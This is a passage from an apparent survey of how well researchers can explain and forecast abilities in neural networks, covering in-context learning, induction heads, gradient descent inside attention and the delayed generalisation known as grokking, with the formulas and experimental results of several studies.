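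*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021), published after GPT-3 had appeared, assumes that documents keep to a hidden theme over long stretches. A model that infers early on that a page is about recipes, for example, will predict the rest of the page better. When the model later reads a prompt containing several examples, it can infer what they have in common in the same way.

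To test this, Xie and colleagues generated a small artificial dataset with hidden themes and trained two kinds of network on it: transformers, the design behind almost all large language models, and LSTMs, an older design. Both learned in context, and larger models did so better than smaller ones even when their training loss was the same. This counts against the evidence Lourie and colleagues cite that models with equal loss on the same data have equal abilities. If the result also holds for real text, someone who forecast the loss perfectly could still mispredict in-context learning.

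Brown and colleagues had left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from the prompt or only recognises tasks it met in training. They thought the answer probably depended on the task, since translation must be learned in training but unscrambling words might be learned from the prompt. The theory of hidden tasks fits recognition most naturally, because its average covers tasks already in the training data.

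### Which training data favour it

Other explanations concern the data. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider describe experiments from 2022 in which Chan and colleagues trained networks to label images, with a few labelled images earlier in the sequence. A network can either store the label of each kind of image in its parameters, which researchers call in-weights learning, or look up the label of a similar image in the context.

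*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) reports that Chan and colleagues found three properties of the data that favoured looking up answers in the context over storing them in the weights. The first was burstiness, meaning that similar items come in clusters. For example, the word "otter" is rare in general but frequent in an article about otters. The others were variety among the images of one class, and labels that changed from one sequence to the next. Networks that got better at one strategy normally got worse at the other, but they did well at both when the data had a few very common classes and many rare ones, which is roughly how word frequencies are distributed in natural language.

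These premises were available long before GPT-3, since linguists had measured word frequencies for decades. They support a qualitative forecast that training on language favours in-context learning more than training on evenly balanced data does, but not a forecast of when the ability would appear or at what model size. The experiments also used labelled images, so applying their results to models that predict text takes a further inference.

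### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. It completes repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B.

It needs two attention heads in different layers. Take the text "your attention, full atten-", where the model splits "attention" into two tokens.

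| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | your | |
| 2 | atten | follows "your" |
| 3 | tion | follows "atten" |
| 4 | , | follows "tion" |
| 5 | full | follows "," |
| 6 | atten | follows "full" |

In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it, so position 3 now contains the information that it comes after "atten". In a later layer, the induction head at position 6 attends to position 3 because it comes after "atten", and copies the token there, so the model predicts "tion". A transformer ordinarily needs at least two layers to do this because the induction head depends on what the previous-token head has written.

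Researchers measure the mechanism by showing the model a sequence of random tokens twice and recording how strongly each head attends, during the second half, to the token it should copy. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on what it has learned about ordinary language. Aoyama and colleagues report that this score rises abruptly and early in training, in models of any size with at least two layers and several heads per layer.

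Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. There is evidence that these heads can copy abstract patterns as well as exact tokens, for instance a colour followed by an object. But Aoyama and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt, who found that a different set, called function vector heads, are responsible when a model learns a task from a few examples. If so, induction heads may explain how models continue "atten-" but not how they translate from three example sentences. They also can't explain why GPT-3 benefited so much more from examples than its smaller versions did, because a two-layer model with 50 million parameters already forms them.

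### Gradient descent inside the prompt

In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues proposed that transformers carry out gradient descent as they process their input. Training programs use this learning algorithm to adjust a model's parameters in small steps that reduce the error.

The mathematics is simple in the case of fitting a straight line. Suppose the prompt contains pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and we want a number w such that y is close to w × x. Start with w = 0 and take one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size η. This gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new x is

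η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ × x)

A simplified attention head computes the same thing. It multiplies the new x by each earlier xᵢ, uses the products to weight the corresponding yᵢ, and scales the sum by η. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, the prediction for x = 3 is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is right. The head produces the same answer as a model that took a training step on the examples, though none of its parameters have changed.

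The equivalence proves that attention can learn in this way, but not that a language model trained on web text does. The attention heads in most language models also rescale their attention weights to add up to one, a step this simplified head omits. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) lists von Oswald and colleagues' paper alongside one whose title is a question about whether pretrained transformers really learn in context by gradient descent.

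### Rivals and different levels

Some of these accounts are compatible because they explain different things. The theory of hidden tasks describes the best predictions a model could make. Induction heads and gradient descent are possible ways of computing those predictions, and the work on data examines when models learn these methods during training.

An experiment by Edelman and colleagues in 2024, which Aoyama and colleagues describe, joins the first two. They trained transformers on sequences of a few symbols, each generated with new random rules for which symbol tends to follow which. The networks first treated all symbols as equally likely, then counted how often each had appeared, and finally counted which symbols followed the current one. In the sequence A B C C A B C C A, for example, a network that counts single symbols would favour C, the most common symbol, while one that counts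 pairs would favour B, which has followed A both times. Counting pairs is the best possible strategy for this task, and the networks did this by forming induction heads.

The accounts conflict on which mechanisms are necessary. LSTMs have no induction heads, yet they learned in context on Xie and colleagues' data, so not every form of in-context learning requires induction heads. Induction heads and function vector heads are also competing explanations of few-shot results. Researchers can test these explanations by disabling one set of heads and checking whether the model still benefits from examples.

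Of the explanations for in-context learning, only the mechanistic ones gave researchers something new to measure in a partly trained model. For supporting predictions, this mattered more than how general an explanation was.

### When the ability fades

In 2023, Singh and colleagues reported another surprising finding, that in some settings a network acquires in-context learning and then loses it as training continues. They called the ability "transient" in the title of their paper, which *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* also lists.

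In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) found something similar in Pythia-70m, a public language model with 70 million parameters. Its best induction score reached 0.93 but had fallen to 0.36 after 67 billion tokens of training. He found no comparable drop in the larger Pythia models he tested. A model with a lower score may also still be able to copy. In a separate study of Pythia models, a New York University team assumed that once a model had learned to give the right answer, it would keep giving it, and their checks supported this.

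The work on training data came closest to allowing for such a loss. If storing answers and looking them up in the context both reduce training error, a network may begin by looking answers up and gradually store so many that it no longer needs to. That should be most likely when the training data contain a limited number of items with fixed labels. But a forecaster couldn't use Chan and colleagues' results, as later researchers describe them, to predict the training step at which stored answers would take over.

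The other accounts of in-context learning mostly do not explain why it can fade. The theory of hidden tasks describes a network at the end of ideal training, so it does not predict when the ability will appear or fade. It is compatible with fading, because a network that has memorised its training tasks still predicts those tasks well, but it is equally compatible with an ability that lasts. Neither an account of how induction heads work nor a proof that attention can imitate gradient descent gives any reason to think that these mechanisms will persist.

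Predicting which strategy wins requires measurable properties of the data. One candidate is the number of different training tasks. The title of another paper in the survey links this number to a form of in-context learning in regression that departs from the ideal Bayesian predictions. Researchers can set the number in an artificial experiment, but nobody knows how to count the tasks in a large collection of web text, although repeated word pairs are easier to count.

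### How much repetition is enough

Aoyama and colleagues used two measures of repeated token pairs to predict whether induction heads will form. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token. *Reliability* is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. They trained 60 small models on artificial text with natural word-pair statistics, in which they set frequency and reliability to chosen values.

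Induction heads formed only when the two were high enough together. The researchers fitted a curve for the point at which the best head reaches half the maximum score:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

For the heads to form when 10% of tokens are repeats of the right kind, about 37% of those repeats must continue in the same way as before. If only 1% of tokens are such repeats, about 89% must. This share, the reliability of the repeats, matters more than their frequency. The heads formed when frequency was 10% and reliability was 50%, but not when frequency was 50% and reliability was 10%, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs.

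Repetition alone was not enough. In text where each token was otherwise independent of the one before, the attention score showed no induction heads even at the highest level of repetition, although other measures showed partial copying. Close to the boundary, the heads formed only if the text also had groups of similar words and a few very common words among many rare ones. This agrees with what Chan and colleagues had found for images.

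### A formula for when induction heads form

The same paper gives a formula for the timing in ordinary text. The number of updates, or training steps, before induction heads begin to form is about

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences the model reads per update and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the heads should begin to form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With twice as many sequences per update, they should form after about 2,170 updates, but by then the model will have read 71 million tokens.

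The number of parameters is missing because it made no significant difference in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads are therefore not emergent in the 2022 sense. They appear suddenly during training, at a point that depends on the settings.

The formula uses only quantities known before training starts and gives a definite training step, so it accounts for timing better than any explanation of arithmetic or MMLU does. The correlation between predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986. This slightly overstates the formula's accuracy, because the researchers fitted the constants to runs they had already completed, and both numbers being compared include the tokens per update as a factor, which makes them rise together anyway. But the formula has only three constants, which leaves little room for overfitting, and repeating six of the configurations with two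 more random seeds gave similar results.

The public Pythia models allow a rough check of the formula. They train on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, for which the formula predicts induction at about 0.8 billion tokens. Howe found almost no induction at 1.07 billion tokens and strong induction at the next public checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion. The forecast is at least 30% too early but has the right order of magnitude.

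Sequence length is harder to generalise about. Aoyama and colleagues found that longer sequences make induction heads form earlier, while Zucchet and colleagues found the reverse in 2025, on an artificial task of recalling paired items. Longer sequences contain more repeated pairs, but they also give the model more places to search. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the added repetition matters more in ordinary text, and the larger search in the recall task. To predict how sequence length will change the timing, a forecaster would have to know beforehand which effect will be stronger.

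### Attention patterns and luck

The formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, but individual runs differ. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Baherwani and colleagues at New York University, measures this variation in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. The researchers looked for the checkpoint at which each model first solved a given task, such as finishing a string of digits that had already appeared once in the prompt.

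Some of the smaller models never learned the task. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, but at different training steps. Larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right digit stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Since probability is a continuous metric, exact-match scoring can't have produced the jump.

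The dependence on size seems to conflict with Aoyama and colleagues' formula. This may be partly because two of the five sizes here are smaller than any model they tested. Aoyama and colleagues also measured where a head directs its attention, while the New York team measured whether the model answered correctly, which may require more.

To find the cause, the team then compared the last checkpoint before a model could do the task with the first one after. They inserted the later checkpoint's attention patterns into the earlier one and left everything else unchanged. With the patterns of the 16 most influential heads in place, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance. For the digit task, these included heads that attended to the previous token and heads that copied. The rest of the earlier network could therefore already do most of what the task required, given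 the right attention patterns.

This is strong evidence about the cause, but it does not help forecast the ability, because the inserted patterns came from a checkpoint that already had it.

Their artificial tasks come closer to prediction. In one, a network had to work out the next state of a row of coloured cells, where each cell depends only on its neighbours. The rule stayed equally simple as the row got longer, but the networks took longer to start improving. With 512 cells, they made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right cells, the networks learned almost at once. One can therefore predict that an ability will come later if it depends on finding a few relevant tokens in a long text. Predicting how much later would require knowing the pattern that the model has to find.

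### Using the previous-token head as a warning

Howe, an independent researcher, tried to forecast induction separately for each run during training. An induction head depends on a previous-token head, so the previous-token head should form first. If the interval between them is regular, the appearance of the previous-token head can be used to predict when the induction head will form.

He trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token score crossed a chosen threshold 825 to 1,125 steps before induction appeared. The median was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to that point. The order in which the models crossed this threshold closely matched the order in which they acquired induction, with a correlation of 0.977. A rule based on the training loss ranked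 the models equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps.

Howe also trained 15 models that could not acquire induction, to test whether the warning gives false alarms. Ten were trained on text without repetition, and five had a single layer. None of the 15 triggered the warning.

Howe then fixed the rule, recorded it publicly, and applied it to new runs. It predicted a 300-step window in which induction would appear. Induction appeared within that window in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language. These are predictions in the full sense, though Howe kept the record in his own online repository rather than with an outside body.

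He also tried to break the rule, and succeeded twice. First, he designed a language in which knowing the previous token is useful in itself. Previous-token heads then formed in all ten models that could not acquire induction, so the rule gave a false alarm every time. Requiring early signs of copying as well as the previous-token signal removed these false alarms. Second, he halved the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters. This made the interval 2.27 times as long, so a fixed delay of 975 steps no longer worked.

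The proportion was more stable. Across 80 runs, the warning came at a median of 84% of the time to induction. Howe's new rule was that induction would appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the warning, and it held in all five new runs with another learning rate. For a warning at step 5,500, the rule gives a window from about step 6,100 to 7,500. That is nearly as wide as the whole spread among his original 30 models, so although the new rule holds when the settings change, it is much less useful for telling one seed from another. He has no confirmed explanation for the 84%.

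The order was the same in public models. In Pythia and two generations of OLMo models, the previous-token head was present at a checkpoint where induction was still weak or absent. But the developers released too few early checkpoints to accurately measure the interval between the two.

Howe had developed his methods on grokking, a network's late move from memorising its training data to generalising. Using 466 existing runs, he built a forecaster that gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on runs with new seeds, about 60% of the delay before generalising. It failed on runs in which researchers had interfered with the size of the network's parameters, which disrupted the features that had prevented false alarms. For networks learning arithmetic, no forecaster kept false alarms below 5%. Another signal had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a fresh test it mainly detected that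 someone had intervened, and it raised false alarms.

In the cases that worked, the researchers already knew what to look for. Aoyama and colleagues measured an attention pattern that others had described, and Howe chose his warning sign because the two-step mechanism requires it. Nobody could have used either method before GPT-3, because no one had yet described induction heads. Howe says most abilities people worry about have no known precursor, and that leading companies usually train a large model once, with no comparison runs in which the ability could not form.

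Even for in-context learning, these forecasts cover only when a model begins to copy repeated sequences. If Yin and Steinhardt are right that learning from a few examples depends mainly on heads other than induction heads, a developer could predict the exact training step at which induction appears and still not know when the model will be able to translate.

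## Grokking: generalisation long after memorisation

Howe developed his forecasting methods on grokking, a network's late shift from memorising to generalising. Researchers mostly study it in networks so small that they can repeat a run hundreds of times and work out what nearly every part does. They have therefore explained grokking in more detail than any ability of GPT-3, which makes it a good test of how much a detailed explanation helps with prediction.

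### The discovery

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers at OpenAI to fill in tables of arithmetic. Most of the tables used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 50 modulo 97 is 13. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

In the best-known run, the team trained a network with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, using half of the 9,312 possible equations for training and the other half for testing. Within 1,000 steps, the network got almost all the training equations right. On the test equations, it did little better than chance until about step 100,000, and it needed nearly a million steps to get almost all of them right.

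The team stopped most of its experiments after 100,000 steps, when this network would have looked like a failure. Two of the researchers, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, later said they found the effect because they had accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On another task, with 25 to 30% of the table in the training set, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. With much larger training sets, accuracy on new equations rose at almost the same time as training accuracy. For one complicated formula, the network did not generalise within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

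### Why people expected the opposite

A network that does perfectly on its training data and badly on new data has overfitted. The usual advice is to stop training when the loss on new data starts to rise. In the division run, that loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, so anyone who followed the advice would have stopped near step 100 and missed the later improvement. Researchers also had little reason to expect the network to keep changing, since training reduces errors on the training examples and hardly any were left. They knew of cases in which the loss on new data falls, rises and falls again, but Power and colleagues note that practitioners considered these unusual.

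Yet in a simpler setting, mathematicians could have predicted delayed generalisation decades earlier. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that delayed generalisation occurs in ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits a weighted sum of known quantities while penalising large weights. Weight decay is a similar penalty used in neural networks, and it shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step.

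If a model has more weights than training examples, some combinations of weights have no effect on any training prediction. Training quickly fits the other combinations, so the training error falls. Only weight decay changes the combinations that have no effect. It multiplies them by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and λ is the strength of weight decay. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, these combinations take about 230,000 steps to shrink to a tenth of their starting size, and until then they distort predictions on new examples. The delay can be arbitrarily long if λ is small enough.

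This argument does not depend on neural networks or on a discovery from 2021. Xu and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Blanc and colleagues with noticing the same delay in simple models before it had a name. But a linear model with fixed inputs only has to lose its distortions, and the argument for ridge regression does not imply that a network learning modular arithmetic will build the rule it needs.

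### The circuit for modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the rule one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The model generalised after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

The network turns addition into rotation. It represents a number a as an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. To add a and b, it then does the following:

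1. It looks up the sines and cosines of the two angles.
2. It combines them with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which gives the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
3. It gives every possible answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. Angles wrap around just as the numbers do, so a sum above 113 needs no extra step. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer one too high scores about −2.

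The researchers checked this by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harming performance.

They then used the five frequencies to look back over training. The *restricted loss* is the network's loss with only these frequencies kept in its output, and it falls as the circuit forms. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples with these frequencies removed, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit rather than memorised answers.

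| Epochs | What happens inside the network | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums and makes no use of the five frequencies | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circuit forms, so restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removes the memorised answers | Jumps to nearly 100% |

So most of the learning happens while accuracy on new sums is flat. It jumps when the memorised answers stop interfering with a circuit the network has already built.

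### Whether anyone could have measured this in advance

Both measures require the list of key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues identified from the finished network. Another run may settle on different frequencies, so knowing the general form of the circuit isn't enough to calculate the restricted loss halfway through that run. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers normally analyse the completed mechanism and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints.

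Nanda and colleagues also tracked how strongly the network's weights concentrate on a few frequencies, whichever those are. To try this measure, a researcher needs only to suspect that frequencies matter. Power and colleagues had found a clue when they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and saw the numbers arranged around a circle. But that network had already generalised, and the concentration rose sharply only in the last phase, so measuring it would have given little warning of generalisation.

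A progress measure can also come from theory. Nanda and colleagues cite 2022 work by Barak and colleagues on sparse parity, the task of deciding whether a few hidden positions in a string of 0s and 1s contain an odd number of 1s. Barak's group proved that training would amplify a particular mechanism and based a progress measure on the proof. Such a measure can be defined before a network learns the solution if someone can derive the solution in advance, but nobody had done that for modular addition.

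A measure that rises smoothly also doesn't show how high it must rise before the jump. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

### Circuit efficiency

Why should a network that already gets every training example right change at all? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed an answer at Google DeepMind. With weight decay, training minimises

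total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × (sum of the squared parameters)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. When a network's answers are all right, it can still lower the cross-entropy by becoming more confident, which means giving the right answers higher scores. Higher scores usually need larger parameters, and the second term penalises those. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces high scores with small parameters. If two circuits both give the right training answers, the network can reduce its total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

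Grokking occurs under three conditions: the network must have access to both a memorising circuit and a generalising one, the generalising circuit must be more efficient, and the network must learn it more slowly. Varma and colleagues built a simulation in which they could change each condition. With all three in place, the test loss fell late. When they made the generalising circuit less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when the network learned both circuits equally fast, the loss fell without delay.

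Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the training set. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it needs larger parameters as the data grow, while a circuit that adds can handle new sums without changing. Suppose the squared parameters of the generalising circuit sum to 100 regardless of the amount of data, and those of the memorising circuit sum to 0.05 per example. The two are then equally efficient at 2,000 examples. With 4,000 examples, the memorising circuit's total is twice the generalising circuit's, and with 1,000 it is half. Varma and colleagues call the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient the critical dataset size. A network should grok only if its training set is larger than this, and otherwise go on memorising.

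### Four predictions

Varma and colleagues derived four predictions from this and tested them, mainly on addition modulo 113.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| With more data, memorising circuits become less efficient and generalising circuits do not | Confirmed, with large differences between random seeds |
| *Ungrokking*: a network that has generalised goes back to memorising if training continues on too few examples, with a sharp change near the critical size | Confirmed; accuracy on new sums fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero |
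| The accuracy that remains after ungrokking doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay | Confirmed; the curves for different strengths almost coincide |
| *Semi-grokking*: near the critical size, a network may improve late but only to middling accuracy | Clear in at least 6 of 200 runs; one example reached 83% |

Testing the prediction about efficiency required networks containing only one kind of circuit. Training on random answers, which follow no rule, produced memorising networks. Generalising networks came from training on large datasets, with a check that over 95% of the output came from the trigonometric circuit.

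Ungrokking is the most impressive result. Researchers already knew that a network trained on a new task often forgets an old one, but here they only removed training examples. The theory also implies that stronger weight decay doesn't change the outcome, because the critical size depends on which circuit is more efficient and not on how strong the penalty is. That prediction was risky because weight decay drives the whole process, so one might expect more of it to matter.

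The evidence from semi-grokking is weaker because the theory also allowed one circuit to dominate completely, in which case no run would have stopped at partial generalisation. The researchers used the theory to choose where to look, at training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples, but finding no semi-grokking there would not have refuted it.

Varma and colleagues fitted an explanation to a known surprise, then used it to find behaviour that no one had reported. Torricelli did the same with the mercury column, but none of the explanations of arithmetic or MMLU scores has led to such a discovery. Varma and colleagues also suggest that circuit efficiency may explain why in-context learning fades without weight decay and stays strong with it, as Singh and colleagues found. The two papers appeared at about the same time, so this was not a prediction.

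The theory still doesn't predict how long grokking takes. Varma and colleagues list as open questions why the delay grows so fast as the dataset shrinks and why generalising circuits form more slowly. They also estimated the critical size from experiments. Calculating it in advance would require knowing how efficient the generalising circuit is, and they measured that in networks that had already generalised. A researcher who had the theory in 2021 would have had good reason to keep training a network that seemed to have failed, but no way to know whether to wait for 10,000 steps or a million.

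The theory also relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues trained their division network without it. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that training itself has a similar but weaker effect, which would fit the observation that grokking takes longer with less weight decay.

### Rival explanations

*Omnigrok* (2022) attributes grokking to the weight norm, the overall size of the network's parameters (the square root of the sum of their squares). A network with a large norm can fit the training data in many ways, but networks do well on new data only when the norm is within a moderate range. On this account, the network first memorises the training data at a high norm, then generalises once weight decay has slowly reduced the norm to that range.

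Other researchers emphasise a change from "lazy" to "rich" training. In the lazy phase, a network fits the data using the more or less random features it started with. In the rich phase, it learns new features suited to the task. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, reviews a 2024 paper by Kumar and colleagues, who found grokking of this kind with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It occurred only when there was enough data for the network to learn useful features, but little enough that it could memorise the data first. Leon also describes networks that did nearly as well as possible on new examples while still remembering the wrong labels in their training data. A network therefore does not always need to remove its memorised answers, as Nanda's did, in order to generalise.

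In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) attribute the fact that grokking so often fails without weight decay to rounding. After a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores, which makes it more confident without changing its answers. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves exactly 1. Once scaling has put the right answer's score about 16 above all the others, the computer therefore rounds that answer's probability to 1 and the loss on that example to 0, and the training signal for the right answer vanishes.

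Prieto and colleagues tested this in two ways. They replaced the formula that turns scores into probabilities with one that grows more slowly, and the networks grokked without weight decay. They also removed the part of each parameter update that only scales up the scores, and the networks generalised with almost no delay. The account also helps explain why, without weight decay or a similar constraint, Nanda's networks never generalised from 30% of the table, while Power's division network did so from 50%. Prieto and colleagues found that with more data, a network makes progress on new examples before rounding errors stop it.

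The delay also depends on how researchers encode the numbers. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random 14-digit binary code instead of a separate input, memorising became harder and the network improved on training sums and new sums at the same time. Knowing only that the task was modular addition would therefore not have been enough to predict whether there would be any delay.

These explanations partly overlap. Leon suggests that they may describe one process at different levels, and says that nobody has yet unified them.

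### Delay laws and the weight norm

Other researchers have looked for a formula for the delay itself. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, start from the fact that weight decay shrinks parameters by a fixed proportion at each step. The wait should then be the time this takes to bring the network from its norm after memorising to its norm after generalising:

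delay ≈ constant × (1/ηλ) × log(squared norm after memorising / squared norm after generalising)

With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 and a squared norm that has to shrink tenfold, the delay is about 2,300 steps times the constant. Halving the weight decay doubles the delay. Across 293 runs, the delay changed with the learning rate and weight decay much as the formula implies.

The researchers also used the law to forecast, when a network had just memorised its data, when it would generalise. Over 60 random seeds, the average error was 34.6%, so a forecast of 10,000 steps would typically miss by about 3,500. That is far better than Varma's theory can do. But the formula includes the network's norm after generalising, which would normally have to come from earlier, completed runs.

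The formula also assumes that a falling norm causes generalisation, but a good deal of evidence contradicts this. In Prieto's experiments without weight decay, the norm rose substantially while the networks grokked. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, review other counterexamples, including grokking with a rising norm on images and film reviews, and a sparse network that generalised faster than a dense one with the same norm.

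Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, kept the norm roughly constant by repeatedly rescaling the parameters, and their networks generalised quickly and reliably. They argue that grokking depends on the size of each update relative to the size of the parameters. A smaller norm or a higher learning rate increases this ratio. They could make a network grok when they chose, even after several hundred thousand steps without progress, by raising the learning rate to 0.01, but not by raising it to 0.001.

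Truong, Doan and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to reconcile the two sides. When they trained networks freely, grokking occurred at almost the same norm each time, to within 1 or 2%. They then held the norm at other values throughout training, and the networks grokked anyway. So no particular norm is necessary, but the norm strongly affected the timing:

time to grok ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

ρ is the norm as a multiple of its usual value at grokking. Holding it 10% higher makes grokking take about 2.1 times as long. A 10% larger norm also makes each update about 9% smaller relative to the parameters, but this seems too little to explain a doubling, because changing the learning rate altered the time only about twofold over the range the researchers tried. A likelier reason is that larger parameters produce larger scores in these networks, which also causes the delay in Prieto's account. The relationship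 between the norm and grokking time changed when the researchers added a layer that separates parameter size from output size.

In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), the same research group (Truong, Truong and colleagues) interfered with a network's internal activity while rescaling its norm to match that of normal runs. This delayed grokking by about 8,300 steps. The norm is evidently one of several influences on the timing, which limits how well any formula based on it alone can predict when a new kind of run will grok.

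### How large a network must be

Most of this work is about predicting the training step at which a network will generalise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, study the size at which the delay first appears. In their experiments on modular division, fairly small networks generalised without any delay, while larger ones memorised first. Their explanation is that larger networks memorise faster, and that a network shows no grokking if it can generalise before it has time to memorise.

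They measured the two times separately. For memorisation, they trained networks on random answers containing as much information as the real ones. The number of epochs was about

12.07 × e^(11.1f)

where f is the share of the network's storage capacity that the data take up. At 30% this gives about 340 epochs, and at 10% only 37. The time to generalise fell more slowly as networks grew. The size at which the two times were equal tracked the size at which every random seed showed a delay, although the estimate was consistently somewhat off.

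Song and Ye fitted their curves to tables based on prime numbers up to 139, then extended them beyond that range. The two times stopped crossing at about 168, which meant that for larger primes no network of any size should show a delay in every run. They tested networks of many sizes at 197 and 199 and found none that did. They made this prediction about scale from quantities that researchers can measure separately, but they still had to train many networks on the task until they generalised. Also, the delay appears with size here, rather than the ability to divide.

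### Warnings from early in training

An early sign of grokking may be enough to predict it without an explanation. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for such a sign in the first 400 training steps. They trained networks on addition modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and measured how strongly the training loss oscillated during those steps. A map of oscillation strength across the combinations resembled a map of accuracy on new sums after 10,000 steps. One network generalised at about step 7,000, so the sign could give more than 6,000 steps of notice.

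The forecast covers only whether a network will generalise, not when, and the main evidence is that the two maps look alike. Oscillations are also an unreliable sign of grokking. Notsawo and colleagues note that a high learning rate can increase them without leading to grokking, and Varma and colleagues saw none in most of their experiments, although their networks grokked.

The 2026 paper by Truong, Truong and colleagues uses spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a network's internal activity is spread over the available dimensions, from 0 (all in one) to 1 (perfectly even). Calculating it doesn't require knowing the circuit. In all ten of their main runs, it fell below about 0.61 before the network generalised, by an average of 1,020 steps. They could use its value earlier in training to forecast when the network would generalise, an average of 12,370 steps ahead. They report a mean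 error of 4.1%, but their 95% range is 6,000 steps in either direction, about half the average notice. The threshold was different for another kind of task. In networks of a simpler design, the entropy fell in the same way but no grokking followed, so a forecast based on it would have been a false alarm.

An apparent warning of grokking may also reflect some other difference between runs. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracks two geometric measurements during training. Networks that grokked went through a characteristic sequence of values, while control networks stayed near their starting point. But the controls were trained without weight decay, so the measurements may partly reflect weight decay. One of Howe's signals failed for a similar reason.

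### Grokking in language-model pretraining

There are several reasons to expect less grokking in large language models. The delay is longest when a small dataset is repeated thousands of times, but developers usually train a language model on most of its text about once. Varma and colleagues point out that their theory requires one group of quickly learned, inefficient circuits and one group of slowly learned, efficient ones, with nothing in between. A language model has circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else. These probably vary widely in learning speed and efficiency, which would make any single jump less sharp. *Omnigrok* found grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker than on arithmetic and required an unusual training setup.

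In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, a public language model with 7 billion parameters, by comparing ten checkpoints from its training. Since the model sees most passages only once, they had to redefine grokking. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they gave the model a little extra training to make it follow instructions, then tested it on benchmark questions.

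They then matched groups of passages with similar benchmark questions. In mathematics, accuracy on the questions rose some time after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages the model memorised later. Different groups went through this at different times, so the model as a whole had no single moment of grokking.

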